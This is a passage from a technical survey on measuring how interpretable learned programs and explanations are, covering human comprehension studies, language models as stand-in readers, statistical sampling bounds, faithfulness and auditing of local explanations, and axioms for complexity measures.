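None of the metrics had even a medium correlation, which Scalabrino and colleagues set at 0.3, with any of their measures of understanding. After they removed near-duplicates, 73 metrics remained, and 51 of these showed no correlation. The strongest correlation with the number of correct answers was −0.16, for a metric of the coherence of the text in the code, and it was in the opposite direction from what they had expected. They also trained models that combined several metrics to predict whether a reader would get at least two questions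 right. The best model was wrong in 33% of cases.

Some of this failure comes from differences between readers, as in the LINT studies. The share of correct answers varied slightly more between people reading the same method (a variance of 0.13) than between methods read by the same person (0.12). Five of the metrics measured the developers' experience and their familiarity with the software components in the code, but these didn't help much either.

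Bashir and colleagues contrast this negative result with their own encouraging one. The studies used dissimilar programs, and that difference matters. I would be wary of the contrast if the programs had been similar.

Java methods often depend on outside libraries. Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four short lines, with clear names, that fetch a web cookie. The lines look readable, but someone who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call might fail or return nothing. Karel has only five actions and five things the robot can sense, and a short tutorial covers them all, so results for Java may be too pessimistic about small languages. But LINT was evaluated on only nine programs, some of them deliberately padded, which is a much easier test than 50 methods from real software.

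These scores may also be better suited to comparing snippets than to rating them one at a time. In *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025) trained some models to predict how easy a single snippet is to understand and others to predict which of two snippets people would find easier. Their data covered 150 Java snippets, including the 50 methods from the earlier study. The single-snippet models beat naive guessing, such as always giving the most common answer, by at most 33.4% on average, and often did worse than guessing. The models that compared two snippets beat it by up to 137.8%, or 74.7% when they predicted a particular developer's judgement.

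De Silva and colleagues attribute this to noise in the human data. A harsh rater may give two snippets a 2 and a 3 where a generous one gives a 4 and a 5, but both prefer the same snippet. This helps anyone choosing between two learned policies. However, about 12,100 of the study's 12,500 measurements are students' ratings of how readable a snippet is, so the result mostly concerns people's opinions of code and is weaker evidence of whether they understand it.

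### Feeling sure and being right

In the Java study, *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026), participants said they had understood the method in 69.5% of cases but answered at least two of the three questions correctly in only 50.2%. The study automatically counted a case as a failure if the participant reported not understanding, so the 19.3-point gap consists entirely of cases where participants said they understood but then failed the questions. That is more than a quarter of all claims to have understood.

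A reader can recognise the words and follow the general shape of the code without noticing that they have missed a case. Someone who skims the thermostat program and remembers only the heating could sincerely give it a 5 for interpretability. A score that closely matches ratings could therefore be measuring how understandable programs look.

Tests can be too easy, as the Seeder question may have been, or measure the wrong skill. In the human study in *ReShap*, 50 people received a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and worked out its action in four situations. One path through such a tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97, then whether feature 11 is at most 20.08, and arrives at action 7. A neural network produced these features from the screen image, and nobody has given them meanings. A careful participant can therefore get every answer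 right by comparing numbers, without understanding why the tree's action makes sense in the game.

Such a participant can simulate the policy, which is useful for tasks such as checking a single decision by hand but wouldn't help much with predicting what the agent will do when a ghost appears. *ReShap* also asked participants how much they trusted the tree, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust differs from both abilities, since people may trust an agent because it plays well. Because the study used only one tree, it can't show whether any score would rank trees correctly.

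### Language models in place of readers

Rong and colleagues used the Java data to test whether code that is hard for people is also hard for language models. In one test, nine models answered the same questions as the participants. In another, each model summarised a program 50 times, on the assumption that a model that understands the code will keep giving similar summaries. A model that makes the same mistake every time can also give similar summaries, so a third test compared the summaries with one from a stronger model.

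Rong and colleagues mainly used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of programs marked as understandable that people did understand) and recall (the share of programs people understood that the model marked as understandable). The best F1 score in these three tests was 72.7%, and they describe the results as partial alignment with human readers. But marking every program as understandable, as five of the nine models did in the third test, gives 72.6% on the same data.

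A better measure here is the probability that a program people understood gets a higher score than one they didn't, which is 0.5 for random scores. The nine models got between 0.46 and 0.59. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that these values are close to chance and attribute this partly to the cut-off they used, but this measure doesn't depend on a cut-off. The models were fairly old or small, and GPT-4o was among the strongest, so newer ones might do better.

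The models agreed most closely with professional developers and less with students. Telling a model to answer as a student didn't reliably help. The comparison with professionals needs some caution, because there were only 13 of them and because marking everything as understandable earns a higher F1 score with a group that understands more.

Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, provide another reason not to treat a model as a typical reader. They tested whether models could identify whether a given output belonged to a given program and input. Traditional measures of code complexity only partly explained when the models succeeded, and the rest followed patterns specific to each model. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) instead uses Centaur, a model built to predict human behaviour. The prompts include a participant's earlier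 answers as well as the code, so each prediction is for a particular reader.

### Other readers, tasks and programs

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) note, citing surveys of the field, that a finding about interpretability holds for a specific set of users, a specific application and a specific definition. They checked that running time and program size agree with older user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations, but ran no new study with people. That agreement supports using the two measures to compare broad types of model, but is weak evidence about which of two particular trees is easier to understand.

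The LINT studies recruited mostly young people from computing departments. Someone who has never programmed might find all nine programs equally baffling, which would make any ranking useless to them. An expert might find them all easy. The MicroRTS group had less programming experience than the Karel group, but the two groups read different programs in different languages, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of experience.

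The task also matters, because recognising a video takes less understanding than finding a bug or predicting what the agent will do on a new map. A score validated on the first task may fail on the others. In the Java study, people took between 3 and 1,649 seconds to decide that they had understood a method, and a score with a single value per program can't reflect such differences.

New kinds of program are probably the hardest problem, because a score is most useful for programs that nobody has tested on people. None of the nine programs in the LINT studies contains a weighted sum like the one in the CartPole line. Bashir and colleagues expect that trees built from such sums would be uninterpretable both by LINT's measure and to people with general programming experience, though experts might understand small ones. They didn't test this, and the correlations for Karel and MicroRTS can't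 show whether they are right.

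## Statistical guarantees for a score

User studies test whether a score tracks understanding. Mathematics can settle the more modest question of how far a measured score may be from its true value. For action agreement, this estimation guarantee can be proved in one line of probability theory.

### Sampling states

Suppose a tester draws $n$ states independently from some distribution and checks in each one whether the original program and the rebuilt one choose the same action. Let $p$ be the true agreement, meaning the chance of a match in a state from that distribution, and let $\hat p$ be the share of matches in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives

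$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(40)/2n}$ at 95% confidence. With 200 states the margin is about 0.096. Halving the margin requires four times as many states, so a margin of 0.02 requires 4,612.

For the faulty explanation of the thermostat, which leaves out the cooling, the true agreement over all 40 temperatures is 0.625. A tester who tries 200 random temperatures will measure an agreement between 0.529 and 0.721 at least 95% of the time.

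The inequality holds for any two programs, provided the tester chose them before looking at the sample. A network with a million weights needs no more test states than a program with three lines. If a search compares 1,000 candidates on the same 200 states and keeps the top scorer, that candidate's score is probably partly due to luck. A margin that covers all 1,000 at once has $\ln(40{,}000)$ in place of $\ln(40)$, which raises it from 0.096 to 0.163. This fairly small increase corrects for luck, but it doesn't help against explanations that contain a hidden list of weights, because their high agreement is real.

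### Chance in the explanation and in the reconstruction

In LINT, one language model explains a program and a second rebuilds it, so chance enters through both models as well as through the choice of states. The explainer may write a good explanation in one run and a poor one in the next, and the reconstructor may turn the same explanation into different programs.

Suppose the explainer describes the thermostat completely half of the time and omits the cooling the other half, and the reconstructor never makes a mistake. The score is then 1.0 or 0.625 with equal probability, and its expected value is 0.8125. A tester who generates one explanation and rebuilds the program from it five times will get the same score each time, either 1.0 or 0.625, and further reconstructions from that explanation wouldn't improve the estimate. If the tester generates five new explanations instead, the standard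 deviation of the average score is about 0.08.

More generally, let $\sigma_E^2$ be the variance that comes from the explanations and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance that comes from the reconstructions. With $a$ explanations and $b$ reconstructions of each, the variance of the mean score is

$$\frac{\sigma_E^2}{a}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{ab}.$$

The 2023 version of LINT has $a=1$ and $b=5$. The later version repeats the whole procedure, so $a=5$ and $b=1$. This version uses the same number of reconstructions and accounts for both kinds of randomness.

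The 2023 version also keeps the best of its five results, which biases the score upward. Suppose the reconstructions' scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The best of $k$ scores lies below $x$ only if all $k$ do, which has probability $x^k$, so the expected best score is $k/(k+1)$, or 0.83 for five trials. More trials increase the bias, because the expected best score approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

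Taking the best of several trials biases the score upward whenever some reconstructions from the same explanation turn out better than others. Bashir and colleagues argue that a few trials are safe because the space of programs is so vast that the model is unlikely to hit on the right one by chance. This is a good answer to the worry about blind guessing, but the bias can arise without blind guessing. It can also hide real differences between programs. If one program's reconstructions succeed completely 50% of the time and another's 90%, and all the others fail completely, the mean scores are 0.5 and 0.9. The expected best of five is 0.97 for the first program and almost exactly 1 for the second, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.03.

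Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent runs as well as to states. Five runs give a margin of 0.61, which is close to useless for a score between 0 and 1. A margin of 0.05 requires 738 runs. The published margins are much smaller because they rely on the spread that the testers observed. For the Karel program that climbs stairs, Bashir and colleagues report 0.932 ± 0.090 from ten runs. The upper end of that interval is 1.022, which exceeds the maximum possible agreement of 1, so the interval is a reasonable approximation but not a proved bound. It also covers only the randomness of the language models, since the test states stay the same from run to run.

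### Which states count

In a house that never gets warmer than 24 degrees in winter, the faulty explanation passes every winter test. With 4,612 independent winter readings, the tester can be 95% confident that the agreement is at least 0.98. This bound is correct for winter, but the tester cannot detect the lower agreement over all temperatures from winter readings, however many there are.

Rare states cause a milder version of the same problem. If 1% of readings are above 24, a sample of 200 misses all of them about 13% of the time. The guarantee still holds, because the true agreement is then 0.99 and a measured 1.0 is well within the margin. However, an average gives a rare state little weight, even if mistakes in that state do the most damage.

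LINT measures agreement in the states that the original program reaches when it runs, but the rebuilt program may reach different ones. Suppose that in summer the house warms by one degree per step, up to 39, unless the thermostat cools it by six degrees. Starting from 19 degrees, the original program waits until the temperature reaches 25, cools the house back to 19 and repeats the cycle. Over 100 steps it cools 14 times. The faulty version disagrees with it only in those 14 steps, so its action agreement is 86%. But when the faulty version runs the thermostat, the house heats up to 39 degrees and stays there. In the states that this run reaches, the two programs agree in only the first six of 100 steps.

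The same limitation appears in imitation learning, where a system learns to copy an expert from recordings. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that a good fit to an expert's runs guarantees a match with the expert only near those runs.

### A long run is not a large sample

So far the states have been independent draws, but testers usually collect them by recording a policy as it runs, so consecutive states depend on each other. A room at 21 degrees will be at about 21 degrees a minute later, and a reading on a winter morning makes a hot afternoon very unlikely. If a tester records 1,000 readings on one winter day and treats them as independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.043, which is too small for a claim about the whole year because the readings are closer to a single observation of it.

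*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) discusses the corresponding problem for imitation learning. Longer recordings contain more information, but they don't in general reduce the error of a learned policy, because the data within each recording are dependent. This is true even if the learner has only two policies to choose from.

The remedy is to count runs instead of states. A tester can compute the agreement within each run and average the results over independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality then applies with $n$ as the number of runs. In the MicroRTS tests of Bashir and colleagues, each policy played one match against each of ten opponents in a deterministic game. If the opponents are a random sample from a larger pool, ten matches give a margin of 0.43, regardless of how many states they contain. The Karel tests were also deterministic and used one starting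 state per task. The measured agreement between two programs is therefore exact for that starting state, but it supports no statistical inference about others.

The sampled unit can also be a program. The average score of the 20 MicroRTS policies before obfuscation has a reported margin of 0.015, based on 200 runs, but that margin applies only to those 20 policies. A random sample of 20 policies gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.30 for the average over all policies the learning algorithm might produce. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic when results vary little. Even so, more runs on the same 20 policies can't remove that uncertainty.

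### From agreement to performance

A tester may care more about whether the rebuilt program does its job as well as the original than about whether their actions match. Action agreement implies something about how well the rebuilt program does its job, but often very little.

Let both policies act for $T$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $e$ be the average chance per step that they disagree in the states that the original meets. Start them in the same state and give them the same luck. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same states and collect the same rewards. The chance that they disagree at least once in $T$ steps is at most $eT$. After a disagreement anything can happen, but the rebuilt policy can't lose more than the whole $T$ points. Its expected total reward therefore falls short of the original's by at most

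$$eT\cdot T=eT^2.$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state this bound for imitation learning in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and credit it to earlier work by two of them.

A run of $T$ steps can lose at most $T$ points, so the bound is uninformative once $e$ reaches $1/T$. With 99% agreement, this happens for runs of 100 steps or more. The MicroRTS policies in the later LINT tests had an average agreement of 0.721, which gives $e=0.279$ and makes the bound uninformative for a match of only four steps. However, an agreement of 99.9% guarantees a loss of at most 10 points out of 100 over 100 steps. Certifying this level of agreement takes about 3,000 independent states with no mismatches.

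Ross and colleagues describe cases in which the loss really grows quadratically, so the square is not just an artefact of the proof. In one case, a system predicts a sequence of symbols and uses its own previous output as input. With two possible symbols, a wrong output can make all the following ones wrong until a second error flips them back. If the error rate is 0.1% when the previous symbol is correct, the expected number of mistakes in 100 steps is about 4.7, compared with 0.1 if errors did not carry over.

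They also prove a better bound that uses different measurements. Let $e'$ be the disagreement in the states that the rebuilt policy itself meets, and suppose that one wrong action never costs more than $u$ if the original policy takes over straight afterwards. The loss is then at most $uTe'$. In the summer house, count one point of cost for each step above 24 degrees. A single missed cooling adds at most one such step if the original thermostat takes over next, so $u=1$. With $e'=0.94$, the bound allows 94 extra hot steps, and the actual number is 80. The bound based on the original's states allows 1,400 extra hot steps in a run of 100. So a tester who wants to know how the rebuilt program will perform should let it run and measure agreement there, which LINT's action metric doesn't do. (The return metric, which compares rewards, measures the difference in performance directly.)

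Foster and colleagues avoid the square in another way, by counting whole runs in which the two policies disagree at least once. If such a run has probability $\rho$ and the largest possible total reward is $R$, the loss is at most $R\rho$, whatever the number of steps. For the kind of policy discussed here, $\rho$ is the same whether the original or the rebuilt policy chooses the actions. If a tester plays 200 independent runs and finds no disagreement, then with 95% confidence $\rho$ is below 1.5% and the expected loss is below 1.5% of $R$. However, a single harmless disagreement makes a whole run count as a failure. The faulty thermostat scores 86% by action agreement but fails every summer run that lasts at least seven steps.

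The results above apply to actions that either match or don't. When the actions are continuous, such as the pressure on a racing car's accelerator, the copy is nearly always slightly off, and small errors can grow faster than $T^2$. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) includes a theorem in which the error can compound as $2^T$, which multiplies it by about a million in twenty steps.

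### Explanations of single decisions

LINT tests an explanation of a whole program. Other explanations cover a single decision, such as "the thermostat is heating now because the temperature is below 18." *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures for such explanations, and neither requires rebuilding the program.

Let $f(x)$ be the program's action in state $x$, let $e(x)$ be the explanation given for it, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of states. Consistency is the chance that another state with the same explanation gets the same action:

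$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\big).$$

Sufficiency also takes in the states that the explanation fits but for which the explainer gave a different one:

$$m^s(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\big).$$

Averaging over all states gives a value for the program and its explanations together. Consistency and sufficiency can differ. For example, an explainer might justify doing nothing between 18 and 24 degrees with "because it is below 30" and never use that explanation elsewhere. Consistency is perfect at those seven temperatures, since they all get the same action. But the thermostat does nothing at only seven of the 30 temperatures below 30, so the sufficiency is 0.23. Anyone who took the explanation as a rule would predict the wrong action at most of those 30 temperatures.

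To estimate either measure, Dasgupta and colleagues take each sampled state, look for other sampled states to which its explanation applies, and compute the share of those that get the same action. (For consistency, the other states must have received the same explanation.) A state with no such partner counts as zero. The estimate is the average of these shares. With $n$ independent states, its mean squared error is at most

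$$\frac4n+\Big(\sum_r p_r\,e^{-(n-1)q_r}\Big)^2.$$

Here $p_r$ is the share of states that receive explanation $r$, $q_r$ is the share to which it applies, and the $e$ in the sum is the base of the natural logarithm. The first term comes from sampling noise, and the second from explanations without a partner in the sample. With three equally common explanations and 400 states, the bound is almost exactly 0.01, so the typical error is at most about 0.1. Dasgupta and colleagues also give a general formula, in which $K\cdot\frac{12}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{3}{\epsilon}$ states are enough for a mean squared error of $\epsilon$ with any $K$ explanations. For three explanations and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it gives about 20,500 states rather than 400, so it is very cautious.

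Accurate estimates require many more samples when there are more distinct explanations. In one experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues used decision trees as their own explanations, with one explanation per leaf, so the true value of both measures was 1. A few samples gave an accurate estimate for a tree with 64 leaves, but for a tree with 2,048 leaves the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples.

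Consistency cannot be estimated from a finite sample if every state gets its own explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by constructing two explainers for an infinite set of states. One gives each state a unique explanation and has perfect consistency. The other groups the states into pairs with opposite predictions and gives both members of a pair the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample will almost never contain both members of a pair, and without such a pair it cannot distinguish the two explainers. This is a problem for explanations written by a language model, which rarely words two explanations identically.

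Grouping similar explanations helps, but it changes what is being measured. SHAP, a popular method that divides credit for a prediction among the inputs, has perfect consistency by construction. On a set of census records, its estimated consistency was 0.02, because nearly every explanation was unique. Rounding the numbers in each explanation to one decimal place raised the estimate to 0.95, but that estimate applies to the rounded explanations.

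Like action agreement, the two measures depend on $\mu$. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two populations with different shares of high earners and compared four explainers. Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a simple rule, was the most consistent in one population, and SHAP was the most consistent in the other. A tester who sampled only one population would have recommended the wrong method for the other. Dasgupta and colleagues leave aside whether an explanation makes sense to a user, which they call "inextricably linked to vagaries of human cognition".

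### Explanations fitted to data

Some explainers learn from a limited set of recorded examples and can overfit, producing explanations that look accurate on those examples but fail on new ones. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) prove a bound on this gap in accuracy. Their explanation for a point is a simple function, usually linear, that approximates the model nearby. They measure its error by drawing a real data point, picking a second point close to it, and checking how well the second point's explanation predicts the model's output at the first.

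With $m$ recorded examples, the average error on new data exceeds the error on the recorded examples by at most something of the order

$$\rho\cdot\mathcal R\cdot\ln m.$$

$\mathcal R$ describes how flexible the simple functions are and typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. The factor $\rho$ increases as the neighbourhoods of the examples overlap less, from 1 if they coincide to $\sqrt m$ if they are completely separate. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound is about 0.01 for identical neighbourhoods and about 1 for separate ones. It is about 0.1 in a simple setting where each neighbourhood covers 1% of the data.

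Wider neighbourhoods tighten the bound but make it harder for a simple function to fit the model across the whole neighbourhood. On several small data sets, Li and colleagues found widths that kept the bound reasonably tight and the fit reasonably good. They note that for images the neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also applies only to the average explanation, so a particular user may still have received a bad one.

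### Auditing an explainer from the outside

The tester in these examples wants to know the truth, but a company that explains its decisions on job applications may prefer explanations that make it look fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how much data an outsider would need to detect misleading explanations.

The auditor sees only a random sample of cases, with the decision and the explanation for each. An explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple rule that supposedly holds there. The explanation's local loss is the share of cases in the region for which the rule gives the wrong decision. The auditor tries to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some threshold $\gamma$.

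To check a rule, the auditor needs other cases from its region, so the critical quantity is the probability $\lambda$ that a random case falls in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditing procedure that succeeds with roughly

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, up to logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the accuracy. They also prove that no procedure can do much better in general. For any auditor there are a classifier and an explainer for which a sample much smaller than about $1/\lambda$ leads to a wrong estimate at least a third of the time.

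This matters because the regions can be very small. In an artificial example with data on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or applies to a region with probability at most $3^{1-d}$. With 20 dimensions, an auditor would need more than a billion cases to expect one in a region that small. They believe that explanations of image classifiers have the same problem in practice, but that rules for tables with few columns can be auditable.

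An explainer can pass the audit and still be worthless. If each region contains only the case being explained, every rule is trivially correct and nobody learns anything beyond the decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat a successful audit as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

Learned programs are a much easier case, because the tester usually has the program and can run it on chosen states instead of waiting for rare ones to turn up. With 200 independent states from inside a region, the margin for the local loss is 0.096 however small the region is, provided the tester can generate realistic states there. For some programs, software can check every state in a region. The hardness result applies to people who see only decisions and explanations, such as rejected applicants.

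Explanations can also help an auditor audit the model itself. *XAudit* (2022) examines how much they reduce the number of queries the audit needs. In the worst case, the reduction varies greatly between types of explanation, but in the experiments every type considerably reduced the average number of queries.

### Sampling readers and programs

These are all estimation guarantees, and each holds for one distribution of states. For LINT, each also holds only for the language model that the tester used as the reader, no matter how many runs there are.

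One could sample people instead of using a language model. If 50 randomly chosen members of some population predict a program's actions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.19 for the average accuracy in that population. This would be a guarantee about simulatability itself, but only for that one program.

Justifying the score statistically requires sampling programs, measuring how far the score is from people's accuracy on each, and bounding the average gap. The LINT user studies covered nine programs. Even if those had been a random sample and the researchers had known exactly how well people understood each one, the margin of error on the average gap would be 0.45. Reducing it to 0.1 would require 185 programs. The bound would hold only for programs from the same source, so a new search algorithm or DSL would require a new sample.

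## Formal definitions and axioms

Statistical methods can bound the error in a measured score, but they can't show that the score measures interpretability. Another approach is to list the requirements any interpretability score must meet and check candidate scores against them. The padded thermostat example gives one such requirement, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### Why behaviour isn't enough

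Write $f_P$ for the behaviour of a program $P$, meaning the complete list of states with the action that $P$ chooses in each. A score $S$ depends only on behaviour if one can work it out from this list, so that $S(P)=g(f_P)$ for some rule $g$. Now let $P'$ be an obfuscated twin of $P$. The twin behaves the same, so $f_{P'}=f_P$ and

$$S(P')=g(f_{P'})=g(f_P)=S(P).$$

The score therefore rates the two programs the same, however unreadable the twin is. This rules out any score based on rewards, on how smoothly an agent moves or on how often it changes its action. It also rules out the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour, because that length depends only on the policy, not on the program's text, and so is the same for the thermostat and its twin.

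LINT's explainer reads the program's text, so the argument doesn't apply to LINT unless the explainer gives the program and its twin the same explanation.

### Weyuker's nine properties

Weyuker (1988), in *Evaluating software complexity measures*, proposed nine properties that a measure of a program's complexity should have. She checked four measures, including the number of statements, and none had all nine. Beyer and Häring (2014), in *A Formal Evaluation of DepDegree Based on Weyuker's Properties*, explain the properties and list which of them the number of statements has.

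The verdicts on LINT in the table follow from how the score works. A high LINT score indicates that a program is interpretable, so the table uses 1 minus the score as a measure of complexity.

| | Property | Number of statements | LINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some two programs differ in complexity | yes | yes |
| 2 | Only finitely many programs share any one value | yes | no |
| 3 | Some two different programs have the same complexity | yes | yes |
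| 4 | Some two programs behave the same but differ in complexity | yes | yes |
| 5 | Adding code before or after a program never lowers its complexity | yes | no |
| 6 | Some two equally complex programs stop being equal when the same code is added to both | no | probably |
| 7 | Reordering the parts of some program changes its complexity | no | probably |
| 8 | Renaming variables never changes complexity | yes | not always |
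| 9 | Some program is more complex than the sum of its parts | no | probably |

A score that depends only on behaviour can't satisfy Property 4. Beyer and Häring illustrate the property with two programs that find the smallest of three numbers. One uses nested comparisons, and the other stores the smallest number so far and updates it. The measure they favour gives the nested version 14 and the other 11. But Property 4 only requires that some pair of programs with the same behaviour get different values, regardless of which is higher. A score that rated the padded thermostat as simpler than the original would also satisfy it.

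The number of statements fails Properties 6, 7 and 9 because counts are additive. If two programs have ten statements each, adding the same five statements to both leaves their counts equal, and reordering a program's statements does not change its count.

LINT fails Property 2 because a measured score is an average of fractions of a limited number of states. In a game with a maximum length, the score can therefore take only finitely many values, which infinitely many programs must share. Any percentage with a fixed number of decimals fails in the same way, and this is not usually considered a defect.

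LINT fails Property 5 because adding code can make a program less complex by its standard. For example, if a loop that orders every unit to stand idle is added before a long and confusing MicroRTS policy, the army does nothing, because units keep their first order. An explainer that notices this can describe the program in one sentence, and the reconstructor can rebuild its behaviour perfectly. The lower complexity is the right result for a reader who understands the first loop, but a reader who misses its significance still has to get through the whole policy, so whether Property 5 is desirable depends on the reader.

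Property 8 fits interpretability worst. It requires a program's complexity to stay the same when its variables are renamed, but renaming `temp` to `f0` in the thermostat removes a useful clue for the reader. LINT's explainer loses that clue too, so the score may fall. Beyer and Häring agree that good names help people understand code, but defend the property by arguing that a measure computed from the program can't quantify how much a name helps a reader. Language models have weakened that argument. False names can mislead them, as they mislead people.

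### Passing all nine

In *On Weyuker's axioms for software complexity measures*, Cherniavsky and Smith (1991) presented a measure that has all nine of Weyuker's properties but "absolutely no practical utility" for measuring complexity. They concluded that the properties are necessary but not sufficient for a good complexity measure.

This can happen because six of the nine properties only require that a suitable example exists. For instance, a score could be the square of the number of statements, plus one point for every assignment directly before a loop. Squaring satisfies Property 9, since two programs with one statement each score 1 and their combination scores at least 4. The extra points satisfy Properties 6 and 7 because they depend on which statements are neighbours. The score also satisfies the other six properties.

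However, a longer program always gets a higher score than a shorter one, because the extra points are always smaller than the gap between consecutive squares. The new score therefore ranks programs exactly as the number of statements does, except that it breaks some ties arbitrarily. Yet it passes three tests that the number of statements fails. It also rates the CartPole line, which has four multiplications, as simpler than the thermostat.

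DepDegree, the measure that Beyer and Häring favour, is better motivated, as it starts from the idea that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. For each use of a variable, it counts the assignments that could have supplied the value, and adds up the counts. The thermostat's two tests each use the temperature once and contribute 2, while the tests in the twin contribute 5.

Beyer and Häring prove that DepDegree has all nine properties. Other authors, citing criticism by Zuse, had claimed that no single measure could have all nine. Beyer and Häring reply that Zuse presumably worked from an earlier version of the list, which is no longer available.

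Beyer and Häring's proof of Property 2 seems to have a gap. The statement `x ← 1` uses no variable and adds nothing to DepDegree. They set aside counterexamples in which no data flows from one statement to another within a block. But a program can start with `a ← 1` and `b ← a`, which do pass data along, and its DepDegree stays at 1 however many copies of `x ← 1` follow. This also matters in practice, because someone could pad a program with hundreds of such lines without changing its DepDegree.

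The lecture slides *Software Metrics and Quality Engineering* (Tian, 2017) list several other responses to Weyuker. In one, Tian and Zelkowitz base universal axioms on only some of Weyuker's properties. Using only some of them also makes sense for interpretability, where Property 4 is indispensable and Property 8 is probably a mistake.

### Interpretability as a commuting diagram

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) makes the reader part of the definition of interpretability, whereas Weyuker's properties don't mention a reader. It formalises the idea, also found in the textbook chapter *Interpretability*, that a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can consistently predict its results.

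Picture a square. The top left corner is the input as the program receives it, and the top right corner is the program's output. The bottom corners are the same input and output in the user's own terms. The program $m$ runs along the top edge, the user's inference $h$ runs along the bottom, and a translation $\tau$ runs down each side. There are two routes from the top left to the bottom right. One can run the program and translate its output, or translate the input and let the user predict the output. The diagram commutes if both routes always give the same answer:

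$$\tau(m(x))=h(\tau(x))\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

Barbiero and colleagues call this inference equivariance, and they define a function as interpretable for a user if it holds.

Suppose the thermostat reads 15 from its sensor and sends the boiler the code 1, which translates as "heat". On the other route, 15 translates as "15 degrees", and a user who has understood the program predicts "heat", so the two routes agree. At 30 degrees the program sends the code for cooling, but a user who believes the faulty explanation predicts that nothing will happen. For this user the routes agree at 25 of the 40 temperatures. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so the thermostat is partially interpretable for this user. The share of states in which the routes agree is the action agreement between the program and the user's idea of it.

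A bad translation can make the task impossible. If it turns every temperature below 20 into "cold", the user can't know that the program heats at 17 degrees and does nothing at 19.

In principle, every function is interpretable to some user, because the diagram commutes when the user computes exactly what the program computes and the translations change nothing. For example, a network with a million weights is interpretable to anyone who can reliably do a million multiplications. Barbiero and colleagues accept this consequence and add that not every user can easily understand every interpretable function. The definition therefore excludes no function until someone specifies $h$.

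The behaviour-only argument also applies to it, because $m$ in the diagram is a function and not a text, and the thermostat and its twin are the same function. In an appendix, Barbiero and colleagues add that users should also understand the model's parameters well enough to change them and still predict the results. This requirement separates the two programs. The thermostat contains two numbers, 18 and 24. The twin contains five, and changing its 30 to 10 produces a thermostat that cools the room between 11 and 17 degrees. Nobody can predict this without understanding the dead branches. However, someone who only wants to know what the unedited twin will do doesn't need to predict the effect of the edit.

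When a user relies on an explanation, the diagram has two stacked squares, one between the program and the explanation and one between the explanation and the user. Suppose the explanation matches the program in 90% of states, and the user correctly works out what the explanation implies in 90% of states. The user is then right about the program in at least 80% of states, since at worst the two kinds of error occur in different states. This is a modest comprehension guarantee. A faithfulness guarantee can establish how often the explanation matches the program, but establishing how often the user interprets it correctly requires evidence about the user.

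### How much checking it takes

The obvious way to verify that the diagram commutes is to try every input. That takes 40 checks for the thermostat, but a program with $D$ yes-or-no inputs requires $2^D$. For a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels, this is about $1.3\times10^{30}$, and a computer that made a billion checks per second would need some 40 trillion years. (Barbiero and colleagues write that the number exceeds the atoms in the observable universe. The usual estimate is about $10^{80}$ atoms, so that would take an image of about 17 by 17 pixels.)

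Barbiero and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, one has to check at most $2^K$ combinations of $K$ concepts, where $K$ is smaller than $D$. First, the original inputs must add no information about the output once one knows the concepts. Second, the translation must be sound, meaning that the program's concepts and the user's apply to the same objects.

The thermostat needs only two concepts, "below 18" and "above 24". They can occur in three combinations, so three checks replace 40. But this works only if the translation is sound. If the user knows that the program heats when it is cold, but takes "cold" to mean below 16, all three checks succeed and the user still makes wrong predictions at 16 and 17 degrees. The theorem's count does not include the work of establishing that the user's definition of "cold" matches the program's.

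The conditions even allow the program's output to be the only concept. The output contains all the relevant information about itself, and the table becomes trivial. But then the user has to agree with the program about when the concept "the program heats here" applies, which was the original problem.

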